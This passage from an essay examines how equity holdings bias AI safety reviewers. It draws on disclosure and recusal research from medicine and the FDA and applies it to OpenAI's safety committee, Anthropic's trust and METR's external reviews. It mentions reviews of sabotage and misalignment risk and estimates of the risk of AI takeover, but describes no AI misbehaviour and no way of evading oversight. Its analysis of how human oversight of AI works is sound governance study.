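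| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. Guessers trusted the advice less, and the gap between the suggestion and their own guess grew by about $2.50, but the suggestions had risen by $4. Guessers earned less with disclosure, though the difference in earnings fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

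Cain suggests that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount the advice, and that they may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. The second explanation seems more relevant to AI reviewers. If everyone at a company knows that their colleagues own shares, and the company has published this, a reviewer might feel that readers can look after themselves.

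In the experiment, people tended to guess too low, so the exaggeration pushed the average guess almost exactly to the true average. Individual guesses were nevertheless less accurate, because they varied more. A second experiment avoided the problem of low guesses by using house prices, which the advisers could judge fairly well. Among 261 participants, advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000.

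*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported the house-price study, which Sunita Sah repeated in 2019. Her advisers also gave more biased advice after disclosure, but she found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people they advised. There seems to be no newer replication.

Other experiments have not found the same harm. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts* found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not think disclosure made deception more acceptable. Disclosure can make advice worse, at least among strangers who will never meet again, but the evidence does not show that it generally does.

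### Following advice they don't trust

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people chose between two dice lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. Some advisers would win a prize only if the other person chose the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended it without disclosing their interest, 53% of people followed the advice. When they disclosed it, rejecting the advice meant denying the adviser a prize to their face, and 81% followed it, even though they trusted it less.

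People also dislike seeming to accuse someone of bias. This could easily happen at a developer. If a reviewer tells a meeting, "I should mention that I have $3 million of stock, but I think the model is safe," a colleague who disagrees may worry about seeming to question the reviewer's honesty.

Some fairly easy changes can reduce the pressure. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that compliance fell from 84% to 52% when people learned about the conflict from someone other than the adviser. In another version, it fell from 88% to 50% when people could change their minds after the adviser had left. A developer could therefore have its legal staff circulate the holdings in writing before a meeting and let members submit their views privately afterwards. Readers of a published report face much less of this pressure because they never meet the reviewer.

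### When disclosure helped

Unlike the coin experiment, *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers helped people estimate the number of filled dots in a large grid. They could choose to earn $5 if the person's estimate was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When their choice would stay secret, 63% took the $10 deal, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of people whose estimates were accurate rose from 14% to 35%.

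A second version, with university alumni as advisers, had a similar result. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when it was disclosed. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well, because the people receiving advice could see when an adviser had declined to disclose. All the advisers who had turned down the conflict chose to say so.

These results are the most encouraging for anyone who favours disclosure, but they involve giving up the chance of an extra $5, while an AI reviewer might have to give up several million dollars. The reviewer also needs a choice, which a company that pays everyone partly in shares doesn't offer. Sah adds that people are more likely to avoid a conflict if they know beforehand that they will have to disclose it. A developer should therefore tell job candidates about its disclosure rules before they sign, because they will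 already own the shares by the first review.

The effect of disclosure also seems to depend on the culture around the adviser. In Sah's studies of working advisers, disclosure improved advice where professional norms put the client first and worsened it where norms favoured profit. AI developers have both kinds of norms, so it is hard to predict how disclosure would affect their staff's advice.

Readers do not respond consistently either. The Cleveland Clinic tried sending patients a letter before their appointments if their doctor had industry ties worth $20,000 or more. Sah reports that 57% of patients knew about the ties afterwards, but they trusted their doctors as much as patients who got no letter. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger reaction in a randomised survey of economists and members of the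 US public. A conflict reduced their trust in a paper's findings by 28% on average, though this varied widely by type of conflict.

Nobody knows if 28% is the right amount. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, a 2026 article, quotes a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* on how hard it is for non-specialists to spot a biased opinion. But people can also be too distrustful. In *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, Sah and Feiler (2020) point out that much earlier research equated having a conflict with giving bad advice, although plenty of people with conflicts give good advice. Graham et al. (2025), a review of research on conflicts of interest in medicine, calls for more work on policies other than disclosure.

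### A specimen entry

The disclosure "Our reviewers may own shares in the company" is close to useless. Most readers would assume it anyway, and it gives them no reason to trust one reviewer more than another. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they could compare it with unconflicted advice. But this worked only under nearly perfect conditions, in which people received both opinions at once, knew which was which, and saw advice that was clearly biased. If all the reviewers own equity, readers have no unconflicted opinion to use for comparison.

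More detailed disclosure would help. The entry below is an invented example for Lena Marsh, a reviewer at a listed developer. The developer's shares trade at $100, and it decided to release a model on 10 February 2027. The board and a regulator see the middle column, and the public sees the right-hand column.

| Item | Filed privately | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Lena Marsh | Biology specialist, review group |
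| Part in the decision | Wrote the biological risk assessment; one of seven members who advised on release | The same |
| Vested shares | 12,000, worth $1.2 million | Total equity of $1 million to $5 million |
| Unvested shares | 18,000, worth $1.8 million; 1,500 vest each quarter, next on 1 March | More than half of the equity is unvested |
| Options | 5,000 at $60, worth $200,000 | Included in the total |
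| Loss if the share price falls by 4% | $140,000 | $100,000 to $250,000 |
| Planned sales | 4,000 shares on 15 March | Published after the sale |
| Shares in other AI companies | $90,000 in a competitor, from a previous job | Yes, less than $100,000 |
| Steps taken to reduce bias | A second team repeated the main test without seeing her results | The same |

The planned sale is probably the most useful item in Marsh's disclosure. She plans to sell $400,000 of stock five weeks after the decision, so a delay that lowered the price by 4% would soon cost her $16,000. A board that knew this could ask her to sell later, which would remove the immediate incentive without making her give up any shares.

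The options make up about 6% of her equity but account for $20,000 of the $140,000 loss, or about 14%. A form that covered only shares would omit them.

The developer can fill in most of the entry from its own records, without relying on Marsh's memory or honesty. It has to rely on her for her plans to sell and her shares in the competitor. The entry doesn't show how much of her household's wealth the equity represents, which would be useful to know. Finding out would mean asking about her house, her savings and her spouse's income. Asking only whether the equity is more than half of the total would be less intrusive, and the company should not disclose the answer.

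A low band also doesn't show that a reviewer is unbiased, because it took little to bias people in the experiments.

### Privacy and security

Staff could reasonably object to all this. Most people would not want their neighbours to know they have $3 million, and a published list of wealthy employees could help burglars and fraudsters. The security objection is more specific to AI. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal group might want to bribe or threaten the person who decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. They could learn from an entry naming Marsh whom to approach and roughly how much she stands to lose.

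Other professions have accepted a good deal of disclosure. Sah notes that US law requires the publication of industry payments to doctors, down to about $10. But these payments reveal much less about a doctor than company equity would about a reviewer who holds most of their savings in it. Publishing the payments may also be less useful than it sounds, since in one study only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website that lists them.

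It makes sense to publish full holdings for the two or three senior people who make the final decision. They usually have the most at stake, and publication would add little risk because the public often knows their names already, and at a listed company much of the information may be public anyway. For everyone else, a job description and a band seem enough, as long as someone outside management sees the exact figures. Even these details may identify people in a small group. If the company has only one biology specialist, leaving out Marsh's name doesn't hide much, and it would be better to publish one combined entry for all seven reviewers.

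Planned sales need more care, because traders would watch them. If Marsh announced a sale and then cancelled it the week before a release, investors might guess that the tests had gone well. So under the specimen entry, the sale is made public only afterwards, but the board and the regulator see the date in advance, while they can still act on it.

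## Recusal when most reviewers hold equity

A board that learned of Marsh's planned sale could also keep her out of the decision. Recusal usually begins when a member declares an interest and someone decides whether it is serious enough to require recusal. If it is, the member leaves for the whole discussion or only for the vote. The remaining members then decide, as long as they form a quorum, the minimum number needed for a valid decision.

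Leaving only for the vote is much weaker than leaving for the discussion as well. A biology specialist who spends an hour explaining why a worrying result is harmless, and then abstains, may already have decided the outcome.

### When the quorum runs out

Suppose a review body has five members and a quorum of three. If one member owns shares in the company, that member can recuse themselves and the other four can decide. If two own shares, both can recuse themselves as long as the other three attend. If three or more own shares and recuse themselves, at most two members are left and the body can't act.

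The risk of getting stuck rises quickly as conflicts become more common. If each of the five members has a 10% chance of a conflict, independently of the others, three or more will have one at about 1% of meetings, leaving the body stuck. At 28%, roughly how often FDA advisers disclosed a conflict in the early 2000s, the body gets stuck at 14% of meetings, and at 90%, it gets stuck at 99%. Adding members or naming substitutes doesn't help a developer if the new people are also employees with shares.

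A body can also have enough members but lack the expertise it needs. The FDA's draft guidance recommends that a DMC's charter define its quorum by scientific discipline as well as by number. An FDA advisory committee once discussed the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

A DMC usually follows a single trial from start to finish, so a member who owned the sponsor's shares would have to leave every closed session. It is simpler to choose somebody else, which is why the FDA wants sponsors to screen candidates before appointing them. A developer's staff review body has the same problem, because every model it reviews belongs to the company that issued the shares. Recusal could still deal with occasional conflicts, such as when a reviewer's spouse works for a supplier.

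A developer could try to keep its quorum by ignoring small holdings, but the threshold would have to be very high. In the mid-2000s, the FDA automatically excluded advisers who had more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. Marsh's equity is worth $3.2 million, 32 times that limit.

When nearly every reviewer has a conflict, whoever rules on recusals gains a lot of power. A chief executive who wanted a release could remove the most cautious reviewer for holding shares and keep colleagues who hold just as many. A fixed rule, applied by someone outside management, would make this harder. The rule would also have to cover senior leaders. If Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer both stepped aside, someone else, presumably the board, would have to decide.

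### The federal rule for FDA advisers

Researchers have studied recusal most closely at the FDA's advisory committees. Unlike DMCs, these panels of outside experts publicly advise the agency itself on questions such as whether to approve a drug. A committee usually considers different companies' products at different meetings, so an expert recused from one meeting can often attend the next.

The FDA generally appoints standing members as special government employees, which makes them subject to a criminal conflict-of-interest law. The United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), known as section 208, bars federal employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter where they know they have a financial interest. The ban covers advice as well as votes, so an adviser with such an interest can't argue for a drug and then abstain. It also applies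 to the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a prospective employer, and any organisation the person serves as a director or employee. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) explains in *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) that employees must step aside if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on any of these interests.

An agency can waive the ban in writing if it decides the interest is too small to affect the person's work. It can also waive the ban for advisory committee members if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

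According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), committee members fill out a confidential form before each meeting, and FDA staff decide whether to exclude them or seek a waiver. If the FDA grants a waiver, it must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for granting the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

In January 2025, for example, it let a member who owned stock in two competing companies advise on an injection for leg pain. The stock was worth between $25,000 and $50,000, less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

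GAO looked at 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025, for which the FDA issued 496 invitations to members. Members withdrew or the FDA excluded them 15 times, about 3% of invitations. The FDA granted only one financial waiver, in the injection case. It also authorised members to take part seven times despite relationships that might have made them look partial.

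Judging by these numbers, the FDA can usually find advisers without serious conflicts. It is harder to tell whether the agency judges those conflicts consistently, because it withdrew its guidance on the subject in 2019 and had not published a replacement by March 2026.

Section 208 doesn't apply to a private company's staff, but a developer could write a similar rule into its safety policy and have an outside director grant waivers. Because the company needs nearly all its reviewers' expertise, the director would have a good reason to grant nearly every request. Congress dealt with a milder version of this problem in 2007 by capping the number of waivers the FDA could grant. Waivers became less frequent, but Congress removed the cap in 2012. A developer that allowed only one waiver per review would have to find other reviewers who owned no equity.

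### Whether conflicts changed the votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. There were only 22 recusals, about 1% of the times a member was due to take part.

The voting analysis covered 76 meetings about particular products. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed the result at any meeting.

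Part of that difference is arithmetic. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, excluding their votes cuts the margin from 12 to 9, even though they voted like everyone else. Of the 76 votes, 34 were unanimous.

Comparing members within the same meeting avoids this problem. Lurie and colleagues found that members with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for it, although they had a financial reason to vote against it.

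For ties to the drug's own maker, the estimate was in the opposite direction, but it came from only 11 meetings and was too imprecise to show much. The FDA may also have already screened out the members with the strongest ties to the maker. Lurie and colleagues also suggest that people with ties to any drug company may simply have a better opinion of the industry.

In 2005, in a vote outside the study, FDA advisers considered three COX-2 inhibitors, the class of painkillers that includes Vioxx. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the votes of the advisers who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting was unusually contentious, so it is a poor guide to how often recusal would change a result.

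*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger data set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It reports odds ratios, which are hard to picture, so the last column below converts them into percentages, assuming that 60% of members with no ties vote for the sponsor.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a pro-sponsor vote | Share voting for the sponsor in this example |
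|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (baseline) | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
| Advisory board seat, for the sponsor only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

Owning part of the sponsor but no competitor was also associated with more favourable votes, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, The Milbank Quarterly's press release on the study.

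Most staff reviewers at an AI developer presumably have this exclusive tie. The results don't show that they could cancel the bias by buying a competitor's shares. The estimate for members with both kinds of tie is imprecise, and a rough check using the two p-values suggests that the gap between 1.16 and 1.49 could easily be due to chance. Pham-Kanter also couldn't show that the ties caused the votes. Companies are likely to invite people who already like their products onto their advisory boards, which may explain much of the very large figure for those boards' members.

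Neither study can show how investments worth millions of dollars would affect reviewers. Of the members' and consultants' investments whose value Lurie and colleagues could see, 70% were worth $25,000 or less, and the FDA's rules excluded many people with much larger ones.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 and found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affect their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. The odds of favourable testimony were three to six times higher for speakers with financial ties.

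Even a committee with no conflicts of interest only advises the FDA. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the agency usually followed its committees, but when they disagreed, the agency was more often the side that favoured approval. Recusal on an AI company's advisory group would be similarly limited if the executives who receive the advice still own large amounts of equity.

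### Presenting the evidence and then leaving

Reviewers with equity could still contribute to parts of a review. In clinical trials, a sponsor's staff can inform a DMC during its open session, for instance by sharing relevant results from other trials. They leave before the closed session and may return afterwards to hear the recommendation. The FDA accepts this limited contact because it wants DMCs to be well informed as well as independent.

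A developer could adapt the procedure for Marsh's biological risk assessment. A few days before the meeting, Marsh would give the deciding members her report, the raw test records and a list of every test her team ran, including those it repeated or abandoned. At the meeting, she would present the results and answer questions, and colleagues would explain the safeguards. She would then leave, along with everyone else who owned equity. The remaining members would write the release judgment themselves, but they could send her further questions in writing and keep her replies with the record.

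This requires some members who own no equity, but fewer than replacing the whole staff would. It also makes the members explain in their own words why the evidence is good enough, when they might otherwise just approve Marsh's conclusion.

Marsh would still have a lot of influence because she chose the tests, decided how hard to push the model, and picked which results to put on the first page. A sponsor's staff have much less opportunity to influence a blinded trial this way because they haven't seen the comparative results.

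The list of repeated tests would let the members see whether Marsh's team had accepted reassuring results and rerun alarming ones. It couldn't include tests the team never thought of, so the members should also have enough time and money to order new ones.

The research on public speakers is a reason for caution here, since those speakers also testify without voting. The comparison isn't exact. Drug companies recruit some of the speakers and pay for their travel, so their support for the drug is unsurprising, whereas Marsh's job is to look for problems. Still, the members should treat her presentation as evidence from someone with a stake in the result, and ideally hear from someone who thinks the model is unsafe.

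A reviewer could also step back from only some kinds of decisions. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an OGE page on the federal rule, describes how ethics officials often let an employee work on general policy but not on matters involving specific companies. By that logic, Marsh could help write the company's testing standards but not judge a particular model. This works better in government, where a general policy affects many companies and any one of them may gain or lose little. At a developer, a slightly looser testing standard could speed up every later release, so writing the standards might affect the value of Marsh's shares more than judging one model would.

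### Paul Christiano's recusal

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He kept his job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation wrote in a footnote to its announcement that, in his government role, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

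The second part matters even though most frontier models aren't OpenAI's, because a harsh evaluation of a competitor's model could help OpenAI, and so could a lenient standard that its own models would later have to meet. The FDA's draft advice against ties to direct competitors rests on similar reasoning.

Under Section 208, it also doesn't matter whether Christiano owns OpenAI shares himself. The law counts the interests of an organisation that an employee serves as a director, and the OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in the company. The announcement doesn't cite the law, but this kind of recusal fits it well.

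This recusal protects the government's evaluations from a possible bias towards OpenAI, but it doesn't stop anyone's equity from influencing OpenAI's safety decisions. The announcement mentions no matching limit on what Christiano may do on the company's committee. If he learned something confidential about a competitor's model through his government work, only a duty of secrecy would keep it out of OpenAI's discussions.

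The government loses some of Christiano's most relevant expertise. He had worked on evaluating frontier models, including for abilities that matter to national security, and he now has to avoid that work. He can presumably still help with general research and standards. The center can't easily spare him. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had lost staff, had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center had also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

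OpenAI gains some of the expertise that the government loses. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to provide expertise to the committee. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 4% over the next year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by November, Christiano thought the chance of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than 1%. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano also said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security was too weak to prevent theft.

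Joining the board has not stopped him from publicly taking positions that could cost OpenAI money. He still has to be recused, because the government can't have a separate conflict rule for people who seem independent-minded. Its evaluators therefore can't ask him to help test the next model.

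## Outside members and who chooses them

Recusal only works if someone without a conflict is left to decide. At a developer where nearly every reviewer owns shares, that person will usually have to come from outside. But outsiders may also own the company's shares, earn fees from it or hope for a job there, so a committee made up entirely of outsiders can still have conflicts of interest.

The FDA's advice on data monitoring committees (DMCs) suggests five questions about an outside member: whether they own equity in the sponsor, whether the sponsor pays them for anything besides serving, whether they help run the project, whether they have ties to a competitor, and who appointed them. These questions also apply to members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the external reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports.

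### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024, its nine members were four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five employees, among them the chief scientist and the head of preparedness. A sponsor following the FDA's advice would have kept Altman and the five employees off a DMC. All six left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, alongside three other outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

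Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Kolter still chairs it. Christiano joined in September 2026 and recuses himself from OpenAI matters in his government job. The Foundation named only these two members when it announced his appointment, so it is unclear who else still serves.

The committee formally has more power than any DMC, which can only recommend that the sponsor stop the trial. The terms OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), let the committee require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A document from September 2024 apparently describes the committee's powers more fully,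 but OpenAI had not published it when the statement appeared.

The attorneys general also tried to separate the committee from the company's commercial side. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, and the Foundation had a year to find a second director who wasn't on that board. Christiano seems to be that director, since he is only a non-voting observer there.

In October 2025, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company. On safety and security, these directors have to ignore shareholders' interests, which they weigh in most other company business. They also have to attend annual training on their duties. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even well-informed and conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart.

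A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they aren't employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides who meets this test, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that some directors whom OpenAI calls independent have dealings with it through other organisations. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. They could remove a director they found too cautious, but not a committee member who sits only on the Foundation's board.

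The attorneys general supervise the Foundation as a charity, so in principle they could step in if the committee let a dangerous model go ahead for commercial reasons. They would struggle to prove the committee's motive without a record of its reasoning. Not For Private Gain proposes that they require such a record for every important safety decision. It also proposes full-time staff for the committee, because part-time directors can't oversee thousands of employees on their own.

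### The Foundation's stake in OpenAI

The committee members' own holdings are not public, but the Foundation they serve owned about 26% of the company in October 2025, a stake worth about $130 billion. A delay that lowered the company's value by 4% would reduce the value of that stake by about $5.2 billion.

The directors would not personally lose any of that money, so the conflict is weaker than if they owned shares themselves. Still, the Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work on making society more resilient to AI. A director who cares about this work might think of the $5.2 billion as lost funding for medical research.

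The Foundation also holds a warrant, which will give it extra shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the committee's release decisions towards speed.

A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, so a delay of a few weeks would barely affect the Foundation's chances of reaching it. The warrant matters more for decisions that could slow the company for years, such as refusing to release a whole class of models. The warrant could also make gambles more attractive, because it gives the Foundation nothing if the shares rise only ninefold.

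The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling its shares and investing the money elsewhere. But the shares carry votes that make it harder for other shareholders to remove company directors whom the Foundation supports, so selling them might make the company's board less protective of the mission.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have less of a financial conflict. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning they have no stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

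Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired the trust at the start of 2026. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026. The membership may have changed since then.

A trustee with no shares could still have an indirect interest. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff plan to give away large sums, and a trustee who leads a nonprofit might hope that the nonprofit will receive some of the money. Nothing suggests that this has influenced a trustee, but a rule about equity would not cover this kind of interest.

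The trust's main power is to elect members of Anthropic's board, eventually a majority, and it has a much smaller role in releases. Anthropic briefs the trustees regularly but normally tells them about a decision after making it. Anthropic must get their approval for a risk report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models being dangerous too.

In April 2026, Anthropic changed its policy so that the trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not demanded a review of the August 2026 report. Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time.

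### Anthropic's rule for external reviewers

Anthropic's strict ban on financial interests covers outside reviewers, everyone above them in their reporting line and the reviewing organisation itself. The individuals also can't be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic. A similar ban on financial interests would have ruled out the chair of the VIGOR board, who had $73,000 of Merck stock.

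The wording on other income is looser. Anthropic writes that it should not pick teams that rely wholly on AI developers for their income and standing. A firm that earned 80% of its revenue from AI developers could argue that it met this condition. The minimum rule covers only interests in Anthropic, so it doesn't stop a reviewer from owning OpenAI shares, which the FDA's 2024 draft would advise against.

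Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the company will also have to decide what counts as an interest. The rule has no minimum amount, so taken literally it could exclude someone whose pension includes a fund with a tiny holding in Anthropic. US government ethics rules, by contrast, generally exempt diversified funds.

Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only if two conditions are met or if the trust asks for one. The first condition is that the report covers a model Anthropic considers "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon does not qualify unless it also meets one of these two research criteria.

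The second condition is that the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets this condition. But only Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so it largely decides whether the review is compulsory.

A compulsory review can also come too late to affect the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the trust, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment and hopes the reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust consider the report.

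The financial rule covers only outsiders, so an executive with a billion dollars of Anthropic stock could approve a report that an outsider with a single share could not review.

### What the outside reviewers found

METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face incident, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the company that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR (2026) then reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the time, Anthropic's policy did not yet require the trust to approve reviewers.

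The May 2026 review is the best example of what outsiders can add. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of its tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

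Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them before reporting this result. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers were alarming, which is like repeating only the tests with alarming results. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also listed features of the survey, such as its title, that might lead staff to understate the model's abilities. The list did not include the staff's shares in the company, although most of the 16 presumably owned some.

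METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It based its own view of the risk partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field since its release (METR, 2026). METR could use the lack of reports as evidence only because its review came months after the release. A DMC would be failing in its duty if it waited in this way to see whether patients came to harm.

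METR published two reviews of the August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described their work as relatively lightweight. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published this review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report covered.

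Anthropic could have vetoed the May review and the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it allowed both and removed nothing. METR saw more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's, which makes METR's independence more important.

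### The three arrangements against the trial criteria

| Question | Expected of a DMC member | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's external reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity in the sponsor | None | Members' holdings not public; the Foundation owned about 26% in October 2025 | None, according to Anthropic | None, including the organisation and senior managers |
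| Other fees from the sponsor | None | Not public | Not public | Allowed, within loose limits |
| Role in running the project | None | Members may also be company directors, but the chair may not | Elects company directors | No specific rule |
| Ties to competitors | None to direct competitors | Not public | Not public | No specific rule |
| Who appoints | Usually the sponsor | The Foundation's board | The trustees, after Anthropic chose the first group | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |

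The AI arrangements do comparatively well on appointment. A drug company can usually choose every member of its DMC, whereas Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its reviewers and doesn't choose new trustees. The AI arrangements do worse on competitors and other fees, mostly because so little is public. Of the three, only the committee can stop a release under its ordinary powers, and it has the largest known financial tie.

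### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and would report incidents. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, which covers the evaluators' access and duties but does not address which financial interests they may hold.

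A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. By then, Anthropic had started giving a METR team this kind of access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting company that had announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Even if Accenture owns no Anthropic shares, the partnership gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

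Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them.

Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. This arrangement is stricter on fees than the rule for DMC members, whom the sponsor normally pays.

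The arrangement may still help Anthropic commercially. IT之家 reported that the company devoted much of that week's investor presentation to its safety measures, shortly before its stock market listing. Well-known outside evaluators could make such a presentation more convincing, whatever they later find.

OpenAI has been more cautious about access. Altman promised employee-level access in September, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November fall short of this. He still considers the organisations credible and their planned investigations valuable.

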